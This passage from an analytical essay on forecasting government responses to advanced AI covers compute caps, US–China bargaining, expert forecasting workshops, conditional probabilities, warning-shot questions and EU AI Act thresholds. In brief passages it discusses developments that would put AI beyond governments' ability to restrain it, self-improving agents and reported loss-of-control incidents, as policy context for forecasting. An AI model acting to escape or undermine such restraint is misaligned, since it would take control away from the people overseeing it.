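Larsen and Dean's cap reduces research compute once and then lets it grow with the company, so the seven-year figure doesn't apply to it. The cap lowers capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 15%, a 4.4-fold cut. If the company's total compute triples every year (an illustrative rate), its capability research will be back to the original amount of compute after about sixteen months. The eventual delay in Whitfill and colleagues' model is also about sixteen months, so Larsen and Dean's estimate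 of a year seems reasonable. To hold research compute at the reduced level, regulators would have to lower the share to 5% after a year and to 1.7% after two. A cap on shares therefore also needs repeated cuts, because hardware keeps growing even if algorithms don't improve.

These delays all apply only if the cap holds. If developers keep buying chips for permitted uses during a three-year cap, they can switch them all to research as soon as the cap collapses, and may recover much of the lost time. A forecast should therefore treat a failed cap as a separate case, with a delay between zero and the delay from a cap that lasts.

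### Bargaining, state capacity and who decides

Friedman's main objection is that two rivals can face a shared danger and still have no possible deal that both prefer to no deal. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concession Washington would be least willing to make. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Suppose the US Senate would accept no deal that cut the American lead below six months, and China would accept none that left it more than three months behind. Then no lead would be acceptable to both sides, and better inspections would not change that.

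Friedman also argues that governments are good at particular tasks and that fear alone does not make them good at others. China can direct companies, land and electricity, but is badly suited to open audits and to outside limits on the Communist Party. The United States has independent auditors and courts, but its president cannot easily reorganise privately owned data centres for a decade. Plan A requires each country to have both sets of strengths within about three years.

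The June directive to Anthropic weakens part of this argument, since it shows that Washington can quickly impose a limit on a developer. But Plan A would be harder because, unlike the directive, it requires inspectors, money from Congress, cooperation from China and a limit that lasts.

Kokotajlo argues that rivals can cooperate on AI because they have cooperated before. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other during the Second World War, and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project, yet their officials coordinated constantly against a common enemy. He expects a deal on AI to look more like that than like a treaty with little coordination after signing. He adds that advanced AI threatens the country that owns it far more than nuclear weapons threaten their owners, so each side has a selfish reason to slow down. The comparison suggests that a cap could be adopted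 but might not last, since the wartime alliance broke down soon after the war.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic's post on a discussion forum, raises a different problem. Plan A explains in detail how governments would see and could destroy each other's compute, but not how they would settle what companies may do with it. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while in use. American regulators want a ban and Chinese ones don't, so the question goes to the two presidents, who argue and threaten until Xi Jinping gives way. The critic thinks neither country would put its economy at the mercy of a rival without agreed steps for resolving disputes before either side destroys compute. The warning of dangerous AI would also come from a panel of experts who rarely agree, rather than from something like the radar that detects missiles in the air.

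One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, and that muddling through with full transparency would still improve on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure is an obstacle to signing. That seems right for a forecast of adoption, because officials would be comparing a vague danger from AI with a definite one from the deal. The lack of structure also affects whether the agreement would last. Without a way to settle disputes at a lower level, each one would put the whole agreement at risk, and two leaders who dislike each other could let it collapse over something unrelated to AI.

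They also disagreed about whether China would want a deal. The critic put the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and listed many industries in which China is ahead, from batteries to industrial robots, so China's leaders may not feel they are losing. The author answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The country that is behind usually has more reason to want one, so a change in the lead could shift the reluctance from one country to the other without making a deal more likely.

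A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post suggested an outcome missing from the scenario, in which a US government alarmed enough to make a deal with China takes over the AI companies instead. A forecaster could therefore give a cap a low probability and still expect drastic action. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, notifications and limited inspections with withdrawal periods. These steps are more likely than any of the three caps, and the US–China channel is already one of them, but none of them limits compute use.

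### Whether the option itself will expire

Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that if governments wait until the danger is clearer, a cap might no longer be enforceable. He lists fifteen developments that would make AI harder to restrain and rates how far each could be undone.

| Reversibility | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | Lobbying by AI companies; states refusing inspection |
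| Difficult to reverse | 6 | Chips spread too widely to find; training split across many small clusters |
| Almost impossible | 5 | More efficient algorithms; the release of a catastrophically dangerous model |

Three of the four reversible developments are political, such as governments' positions on inspections, whereas the discovery of an efficient algorithm can't be undone. Barnett also explains that a dangerous model is much easier to prevent than to contain, because training it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while a handful can run it afterwards. The files for the largest openly available models come to about one terabyte, so no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

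Barnett gives no date for the point of no return and doubts that anyone would recognise it. Some of his evidence suggests that there is time. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so governments could probably track new chips for years. He also accepts that governments could manage with less monitoring if they were content with less certainty. It may therefore remain possible to adopt Larsen and Dean's cap, which requires access to the logs of a few large companies, after it is too late for a worldwide ban above 10^24 FLOP. Christiano's practical conclusion is similar to Barnett's. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to brake later.

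The argument implies that more alarm does not always make an effective cap more likely. In this illustration, the political will to impose a cap grows while the ability to enforce it weakens.

| Year | Governments first want a strict cap | They could still enforce one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 2028 | 2% | 75% | 1.5% |
| 2029 | 4% | 60% | 2.4% |
| 2030 | 5% | 45% | 2.3% |
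| 2031 | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

The chance that governments come to want a strict cap by the end of 2031 is 17%, but the chance that they do so while they can still enforce it is about 9%. The enforcement column is the more speculative of the two, and forecasters could do most to improve it, for example by asking what share of the world's AI chips will be in large data centres on a given date, or when a model that can automate AI research will be publicly available to download.

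## Asking experts and forecasters for conditional probabilities

The yearly chances that governments would want a strict cap were invented, because there is no past record to estimate them from. A forecaster can get better figures by asking people who study AI policy or who have good forecasting records. Many of the most useful questions are conditional, such as how likely the US government is to limit compute if an AI accident happens first. Participants in a 2023 workshop answered several such questions, and enough time has passed to compare their answers with what happened.

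### A workshop in 2023 and what happened next

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter that spring called for a six-month pause in leading AI development. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause to human extinction. Subject experts named the developments most likely to lead to each scenario, and the organisers wrote questions about the top twenty or so. Mixed teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters then gave probabilities.

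About 20 people took part, but each question got only five or six answers on average. The published figures are medians, and the median of five answers is the third-highest, so one person can shift it by changing their mind. Aldred therefore describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

The table treats "by 2027" as "before the start of 2027", and the other dates in the same way.

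| Forecast | Probability | Events to December 2026 | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on compute capacity by 2027 | 15% | No limit on what American companies may own or use | Whether the import quotas in the AI Diffusion Framework count |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | President Biden ordered it in October 2023 and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Whether the requirement had to be adopted by the date or in force on it |
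| Three of the largest laboratories jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Sixteen companies made a conditional promise in Seoul in May 2024 | Whether a conditional promise counts |
| US compute restrictions by 2025, if a "moderate catastrophe" happens first | 30% | No such restrictions | Whether a moderate catastrophe happened |
| US–China treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Talks, but no treaty | Still open |

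Biden's order came less than six months after Aldred published the 15% forecast for a reporting requirement, so a question about adoption would have resolved yes, although one about whether the requirement was in force at the start of 2026 would have resolved no. Aldred lists the figure among the chances that hardware policies would be "implemented in the next few years", which fits adoption better. On that reading, the participants gave a low probability to something that happened quickly. This alone doesn't show that they forecast badly, because events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

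The forecasts' measured accuracy depends heavily on how the question's wording is read. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The reporting forecast scores (0.15 − 1)^2, or 0.72, on the adoption reading and 0.15^2, or 0.02, on the in-force reading. If the US adopts no compute restriction in the last weeks of 2026, the average for the first three forecasts in the table is 0.33 on the adoption reading, which is worse than always answering 50%, and 0.10 on the in-force reading, which is much better.

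The wording hardly affects the score on the joint statement, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The question should probably resolve yes, because it asked for a commitment to constrain development under stated conditions. The companies that signed in Seoul, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they would set. Someone who thinks the question required a promise to slow down would resolve it no, because neither the Seoul commitments nor September's accord with the White House contained one.

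The participants also underestimated how quickly technology would advance. They gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would produce a model equivalent to GPT-4 by 2027, but in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that most people judged better than GPT-4.

### Checking that the numbers fit together

A set of conditional forecasts can be faulty before any event has tested it, because the probabilities may contradict one another. For any events A and B,

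P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

P(A|B) is the chance of A if B happens. The overall chance of A is an average of its chances with and without B, weighted by how likely B is.

Aldred puts the chance of US compute restrictions by 2025 at "30% versus 10%", depending on whether a moderate catastrophe happens by then, but doesn't make clear whether 10% is the chance without a catastrophe or the overall chance.

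If the 10% is the chance of restrictions by 2025 without a catastrophe, and c is the chance of a catastrophe, then the overall chance of restrictions by 2025 is 0.3c + 0.1(1 − c), or 0.1 + 0.2c. Participants gave a 15% chance of restrictions by 2027, and the chance by 2025 can't be higher, so c is at most 25%. If the 10% is instead the overall chance, 0.3c can't exceed 0.1, so c is at most 33%.

Participants also gave an 80% chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030. If the risk were constant from May 2023, that would imply about a 33% chance by 2025, which is a problem under both interpretations.

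| Meaning of the 10% | Chance of catastrophe by 2025 | Overall chance of restrictions by 2025 | Chance of restrictions without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance without a catastrophe | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Overall chance | 33% | 10% | Under 1% |
| Chance without a catastrophe | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Overall chance | 10% | 10% | 8% |

In the first row, restrictions are more likely by 2025 than the participants thought they would be by 2027. In the second, the government would almost never act without a catastrophe. The last two rows have neither problem, so the participants may have expected most of the danger late in the decade.

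Another possible explanation for the mismatch is that different people answered each question. Medians from separate groups needn't satisfy the formula, even if each person's own answers do. The questions may also have been about different quantities, since Aldred describes the 15% as being about "compute capacity" and the 30% as being about compute used in training runs. An organiser can avoid both problems by asking every participant for P(A), P(B), P(A|B) and P(A|not B) with identical definitions, and showing them any contradiction in their answers before they submit.

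A similar calculation can produce a conditional forecast that nobody stated. Participants gave a 7% chance by 2027 of restrictions to stop AI models calling themselves through their own programming interfaces. They gave a 5% chance of the same restrictions together with a ban on open release of the most powerful language models. These forecasts imply a 5/7, or 71%, chance that the government would adopt the ban if it adopted the restrictions. That is defensible if both policies depend on the same political change, but participants might have given a lower number if asked directly.

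### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

A forecaster might put the chance of restrictions at 30% if there is a catastrophe and 10% if there isn't. Catastrophes and restrictions could both depend on something else, so this forecast doesn't mean that a catastrophe would triple the chance of restrictions.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government in office is attentive to AI. Whatever else happens, an attentive government has a 40% chance of restricting compute, and an inattentive one never does. Suppose also that there is a 75% chance that an official publicly expresses alarm about an AI accident under an attentive government, and a 25% chance under an inattentive one. If a forecaster learns that an official has expressed alarm, the chance that the government is attentive rises to 75%, and the chance of restrictions is 0.75 × 0.4, or 30%. If the forecaster learns that no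 official has, the chance that the government is attentive falls to 25%, and the chance of restrictions is 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%. These are the workshop's two numbers, yet neither the accident nor the alarm affects restrictions in this example.

The workshop was especially prone to this problem because it defined its condition, a moderate catastrophe, as one or more disasters within 30 days that led a senior official of the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France to express public concern. The condition therefore partly measured whether officials were worried, and worried officials are more likely to act.

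Aldred comes close to treating the difference between another pair of forecasts as the effect of a restriction. Participants gave a 90% chance that AI agents would repeatedly improve their own software if the government did not restrict their access to programming interfaces, and 67% if it did. Aldred concludes that making the restriction more likely could be a "high impact intervention" for anyone worried about self-improving agents. But developers may also be more cautious where the government adopts such a restriction, and their caution could account for some of the 23-point difference.

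Forecasters often don't need to separate an accident's effect from other causes of a response. Once an accident has happened, they need the chance of a response given everything now known. But someone deciding whether to campaign for a policy needs to estimate the policy's effect. To estimate an effect more accurately, an organiser can ask participants to imagine two versions of one situation, with the same president, models and public mood. A faulty safeguard fails in one version and happens to hold in the other.

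### What a warning-shot question must specify

People who study AI policy often expect a "warning shot", an accident or attack bad enough to frighten governments into action but not irreversible. Aldred calls the idea a recurring theme of the 2023 workshop. The idea is hard to test because people use the term for very different events.

The workshop's definition of a disaster was easy to meet because it set no minimum level of damage and it takes little for officials to express concern. In 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, a cabinet-level official, spoke publicly about the visa-application incident. Few people would call that incident a disaster, but the definition has no damage threshold that would exclude it. This may help explain why participants gave an 80% chance to a moderate catastrophe by 2030 but only 2% to one that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

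Surveys can also leave the condition and the outcome vague. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world order in 2035, according to Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, included a question about the effect of "a serious AI-related accident or security incident with international repercussions". Over 70% thought a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent, and 9% expected it to matter little, according to CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Most agreed on the direction, but one expert may have pictured a stolen database and another a mass-casualty attack. More coherent governance could also mean anything from a shared reporting form to a worldwide cap.

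Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, make a much more specific prediction than CFR in an interview with Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Jeremie Harris describes a scenario in which 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die, and says Trump would then meet Xi directly. He doesn't expect a treaty, because the Senate would have to ratify it. The prediction specifies both the event and the response, but it comes without a probability and gives little basis for predicting what would follow an accident that killed a hundred people.

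In Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, forecasters gave a 78% chance that, if AI kills more than a million people before 2050, the policy response will be "insufficient". The condition is clear, but "insufficient" is vague enough that two people who agreed about every law that followed could still disagree about the answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts about a better-defined event, an AI-driven one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event before the end of 2050, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 if it came at all. Multiplying the two gives about a 31% chance by 2035, compared with the workshop's 80% by 2030 for its vaguer event.

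Besides a threshold of harm and the details that any forecasting question needs, a warning-shot question needs a named judge of whether AI caused the harm and two separate deadlines. The 2023 workshop used 2025 as the deadline for both the catastrophe and the restrictions, so a disaster in December 2024 would have left the government a few weeks to act. A question for the next few years might read:

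*If an AI system causes at least 50 deaths in the United States before 1 January 2028, according to a federal investigation, will a federal authority adopt a binding limit on training compute within twelve months of the first such event?*

The question needs to be paired with a second one, conditional on no such event happening, that covers a period of the same length, such as the twelve months of 2028. Only the question whose condition is met will be scored, so it is hard to learn who is good at conditional forecasts about rare events, and participants have less reason to think carefully about the condition they consider unlikely.

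### Testing whether discussion helps

A 2025 workshop used a more formal method to study a different response, in which the US government takes charge of building advanced AI. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* defines advanced AI as a system that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model. Participants had to assume that an American developer would build the first such system by the end of 2035.

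The organisers invited 26 people, of whom six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in a three-hour online session. They followed the IDEA protocol, whose initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Participants studied the definitions and gave a first estimate alone, with reasons.
2. The organisers showed everyone the others' estimates and reasons under pseudonyms, followed by data on past cases.
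3. A facilitator led a discussion of the disagreements.
4. Participants gave a final private estimate, and the organisers averaged the results.

The protocol is a variant of the Delphi method. Both alternate between private estimates and feedback, but this protocol does not push the group towards agreement, because the organisers did not want a consensus to make the answer look more certain than it was.

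The past cases were 35 American innovations in five reference classes, and the choice of class mattered a great deal. The government had led 78% of very expensive projects, 63% of ambitious scientific technologies, 57% of technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% of general-purpose technologies and 23% of notable AI developments. Giving every class equal weight in the organisers' statistical tool produced an estimate of 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%.

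Participants settled well below that, at an average of 34%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The organisers defined this interval as the range in which a perfectly rational forecaster with all available information would probably put the answer.

The 34% is conditional on an American developer building such a system by 2035. If a forecaster gave that a 50% chance (an illustrative figure), the chance of a government-led project building one by then would be 17%.

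Discussion apparently changed little. Participants' first estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in their final ones, although that figure would be 100% if everyone had added ten points. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates after seeing the historical cases, but most changes were small, and the average interval ended slightly wider than it began. A similar session is unlikely to settle real disagreements among forecasters.

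It can catch mistakes, though. When asked whether the military or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project, several participants at first overlooked the condition that such a project existed, so their early answers were invalid. The organisers also split the 34% into five kinds of project, from a consortium of laboratories (14%) to legal compulsion of a single company (3%). The five parts added up exactly to the overall forecast for seven of the eleven participants, and were one percentage point off for three more. The 2023 numbers had no such person-by-person check.

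### What a larger panel expects governments to do

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, plus "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

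The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. If each date means the start of the year, the expert's figures imply a fairly steady hazard rate of 0.17 to 0.20 a year, which gives about a 10% chance in what then remained of 2026.

Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department sent its directive to Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the directive did not count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released the models. OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6 is a closer case. Sentinel, a team of forecasters that tracks global risks, attributed the delay to a White House demand. If an informal demand of that kind counts, an event that the median expert gave a 25% chance of happening by 2028 happened within weeks.

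Panellists who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and pointed to the European Commission's new powers from August. Those who expected a late one argued that companies' own restraint would make state action unnecessary. Anthropic's restraint in April did not keep the government from intervening in June, which gives some support to the first group.

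Forecasts made after the directive were much higher. Sentinel gave a 44% chance, with a range of 30% to 60%, that before 2027 the US government would explicitly block another company's model from public release or put export controls on it. This isn't directly comparable to the panel's forecast because Sentinel's question covers more kinds of action, but the directive had also shown what the government was willing to do. Any survey of this kind goes out of date when such an event occurs. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which reports on a survey of national security specialists, acknowledges that the survey closed before the year's loss-of-control incidents and that these would have influenced the answers.

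Forecasters think treaties are much less likely. Metaculus users gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 25% by 2035. In early 2026 Sentinel gave a 6.6% chance that an international AI body resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, and including both countries, would exist or be agreed by 2029. The 2023 workshop's estimate of 16% for a narrower treaty by 2030 now looks high beside these figures.

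### How much weight to give each group

Experts and superforecasters agreed about restricted releases, but they often disagree on other AI questions. In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the assumption removed most of the gap.

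The groups remained far apart on whether the acceleration would lead to extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of world energy use in a year. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for every such event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming that the acceleration had happened did not close this gap, partly because participants interpreted the acceleration differently even though it had an exact numerical definition. Experts generally took it to mean that AI could do almost any intellectual work, while superforecasters were divided.

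Past accuracy is only a limited guide to which forecasters to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that AI benchmark results had outpaced most panellists' near-term forecasts. People who underestimate AI progress may also underestimate how soon governments will face a decision, but they could still be good at predicting what those governments will decide.

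The longest record comes from political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. An Iranian bomb before 2022 would have increased the specialists' advantage, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it. So a few rare events can determine which group looks better, and the record of government responses to AI is much shorter than this one.

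Readers of these surveys also need to know what the participants were estimating. On one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict how other panellists' votes would divide, and first published the predicted shares as if they were probabilities. The two can differ, because someone who expects 30% of a panel to say that progress was rapid may be certain that progress won't be rapid. The institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected.

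Even a correctly reported median hides a lot of disagreement. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median of 50% for a restricted release by 2030 may therefore combine experts who think it very likely with others who think it very unlikely, so forecasters who use it should also look at the spread.

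## Stating the political judgement in the published forecast

A probability for the political response may come from base rates, a survey or the forecaster's own judgement. Readers can use it only if the published forecast shows it separately, so that someone who disagrees about the European Commission can change that number and keep the rest. Seven steps are enough for most forecasts:

1. Name the rule or commitment that the trend will run into.
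2. Write the assumption about it as a sentence that could turn out to be false.
3. Give that sentence a probability.
4. Forecast the result separately for each thing that might happen to the rule.
5. Publish these separate forecasts, or branches, beside the combined figure.
6. Say how likely the assumption would have to be to fail before the conclusion changed.
7. List the events that would prompt a revision, and say in which direction.

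### How many models will carry the EU's duties?

Suppose the question is how many models will carry the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, its heaviest, at the end of 2028. Which models carry them depends on the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Kumar and Manning's median of 165 models answers the question only if this sentence is true: "On 31 December 2028 the duties are in force and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP." It could be false because the Commission has raised the threshold to 10^26, or because the EU has suspended the duties. The chances below are illustrative.

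| Situation at the end of 2028 | Chance | Median count | 90% interval | Chance × median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold still 10^25 FLOP | 60% | 165 | 103 to 306 | 99 |
| Threshold raised to 10^26 FLOP | 30% | 81 | 45 to 148 | 24 |
| Duties suspended | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined | 100% | | | About 123 |

No government has yet changed the number in a compute threshold, so a forecaster would need a specific reason to put the chance of a rise far above 30%. Suspension of the duties looks even less likely, because the Commission has begun to use its powers. عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an article on an Arabic-language news site, reports that in October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to its late August request for information about their safety and security measures. Such requests don't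 establish that any company broke the law, but the Commission would have little reason to send them if it planned to drop the duties.

The combined figure of 123 lies inside the intervals of both branches in which the duties survive, but it is not the central estimate of any branch. By a rough calculation, the true count has only about an 11% chance of being within ten of 123.

The combined figure's usefulness depends on the reader. A firm that sells compliance services cannot control the threshold, so it may reasonably plan around an average. The Commission sets the threshold, so it needs to know what would follow from each choice. An outsider's estimate of a 30% chance that it will choose 10^26 is of little use to it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because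 a bare probability does not show them how their own actions would change it. They recommend conditional questions instead.

#### What the medians leave out

Multiplying each chance by a median treats the median as certain. In both of Kumar and Manning's forecasts, the upper end of the interval is further from the median than the lower end, so the average outcome is higher than the median. Rough curves fitted to their medians and intervals give a combined average of about 135 and a combined median of about 130. The combined 90% interval runs from 0 to about 280, and it starts at 0 because the chance of suspension is more than 5%.

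The three branches also leave out a lower threshold. Suppose a lower threshold has a 5% chance, subtracted from the first branch's probability, and would bring the count to 400 (both figures are illustrative). The weighted figure then rises from 123 to 135, so even an unlikely branch can matter if its result is extreme.

A count of models above a threshold also differs from a count of models subject to duties under the Act. Kumar and Manning say the Act does not cover models available only outside the EU and may not cover image and video generators, but may cover companies that modify somebody else's model. They also thought that models already on the market in August 2025 might be exempt. But according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*, providers of those models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so any still on the market belong in a count for the end of 2028.

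If a fifth of the models above either threshold were out of scope (again an illustrative figure), the branch figures would be 132, 65 and 0, and the weighted figure would be 99. Such corrections can be as large as the political correction, and a forecaster should make them within each branch before combining the branches.

#### How far the assumption can fail

Suppose someone uses the median of 165 to argue that the Commission should expect at least 150 models. Leave suspension aside, and let r be the chance that the Commission raises the threshold:

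combined figure = 165 × (1 − r) + 81 × r = 165 − 84r

The figure falls below 150 when r exceeds 15/84, about 18%. The argument therefore depends on being at least 82% sure that the threshold will stay. If suspension is the only danger, about a 9% chance of it is enough to bring the figure below 150.

An office preparing for a heavy workload may care more about the chance of 150 models than about the average. On the same rough curves, that chance is 63% if the threshold stays, 5% if it rises and zero if the EU suspends the duties. The overall chance is 0.6 × 63% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 39%. A 39% chance could justify hiring, even though the weighted average is only 123 models.

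#### What would change the probabilities

The table gives illustrative revisions for three events.

| Event | Chance of a higher threshold | Chance of suspension |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 10% |
| The Commission adopts a delegated act that raises the threshold to 10^26 | 90% | 5% |
| The Commission proposes to postpone the duties on the largest models | 30% | 40% |
| The Commission fines a provider for breaching them | 25% | 4% |

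A law's start dates can help a forecaster decide when to look for attempts to change it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, and legislators may again want to postpone the remaining duties as their start dates approach. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, because legislators chose fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards. But they chose fixed dates the first time too, and any new amendment would give them a chance to reconsider the duties on the largest models.

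A forecaster should also update when a possible event does not happen. Suppose they put the chance of a higher threshold at 30%, and the chance that the Commission adopts the delegated act by the end of 2027 at 20%. If the act would raise the chance of a higher threshold to 90%, the cases with an act account for 18 of the 30 percentage points. The other 12 are spread over the 80% of cases without an act, so if 2027 ends without one, the forecaster should lower the chance of a higher threshold from 30% to 15%.

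### Two versions of the same paragraph

Here is the EU forecast with a poor flag:

> By the end of 2028, 165 AI models will carry the EU's systemic-risk duties. Political, legal, economic and technical developments may affect this figure.

The second sentence is true of every forecast. A reader can't tell from it which development matters, how likely it is or whether it would raise or lower the count. The next version uses the same research:

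> There is a 60% chance that the European Commission keeps its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, in which case about 165 AI models will exceed it by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306). There is a 30% chance that the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26, which would leave about 81 models (45 to 148), and a 10% chance that the EU suspends the duties, which would leave none. The average weighted by these chances is about 120 models. Even with no chance of a suspension, this average would be below 150 if the chance of a higher threshold were above 18%. A delegated act or a proposal to postpone the duties would change these chances.

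It is about four times as long, but a reader who puts the chances at 40%, 50% and 10% can calculate a weighted figure of 107 without consulting the forecaster. Once the outcome is known, readers can also tell whether an error came from the count or from the political judgement.

### A capability date with a stated condition

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts are a good example of how to word a condition. In the sentence that introduces its latest dates, the group states the condition that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Readers still have to estimate the probability that this condition will hold.

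Its next forecast had a slightly different condition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay clearly breaks the August condition, because Anthropic could have trained sooner, but it might not break the November one, since six weeks may not be substantial.

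The title of the November post states that it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", without the condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the post's authors, also left the condition out of an announcement that thezvi reproduces in *Quickly, There's No Time*. People repeat titles and announcements more often than the sentences under them. A conditional title would have been clumsier, but it would have given readers the forecast the authors made.

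One can turn such a forecast into a prediction of what will happen by mixing it with a slower branch, weighting each by its probability. The no-restraint column below is illustrative. The next column shifts it a year later, which is Larsen and Dean's rough estimate of how long their cap on research compute would delay an intelligence explosion. The last column mixes the two, with an illustrative 30% chance of the delay.

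| Milestone reached by the end of | No restraint | One-year delay | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 2027 | 55% | 1% | 39% |
| 2028 | 75% | 55% | 69% |
| 2029 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

For 2027, the calculation is 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 1%, which lowers the probability of the milestone from 55% to 39%.

Averaging the branches' dates instead of their probabilities would put the combined 50% date about two months too early. If the chances grow evenly within each year, the no-restraint branch reaches 50% in late November 2027 and the delayed branch a year later. Averaging those dates adds 30% of a year to the earlier one, which gives mid-March 2028. But the combined column reaches 50% only in mid-May, because few of the delayed cases have reached the milestone by March.

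The conclusion that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 fails if the chance of a one-year delay is above about 9%, since 55 − 54 × 0.093 is about 50. The conclusion that it will probably arrive by the end of 2028 holds even if the delay is certain, because the chance of arrival by then is still 55%. The possibility of a political delay therefore matters a lot to someone deciding what to do in 2027, and less to someone who only needs to be ready by 2029.

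#### Fast progress makes restraint more likely

In the table, the chance of restraint does not depend on the speed of progress, which is probably wrong. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects some attempt in the near future to control the pace of AI, because he thinks the speed of progress itself will eventually alarm people. He states this judgement openly but gives no probability.

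Suppose the chance of restraint is 45% in the cases where the milestone would otherwise arrive by the end of 2027, and 12% in the others. The overall chance of restraint is still about 30%. But restraint now occurs mostly in the fast cases, so the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 drops from 39% to about 30% (0.55 × 0.55). A forecaster who expects alarm to rise with capability should use different chances of restraint for fast and slow progress.

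Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The branch therefore needs to define it, such as by specifying a binding limit on research compute at the three leading American developers for at least six months. Without a definition, a forecaster whose milestone fails to arrive could point to almost any delay and say that the condition had not held.

Some of the events to watch when forecasting American law will happen in the new Congress, though an agreement among the developers would not need its votes. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* gives the Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If all of them backed an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the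 House, including at least eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republican representatives. Five Republican co-sponsors in the Senate would therefore barely change the chance of a statute, while a dozen would change it a good deal.

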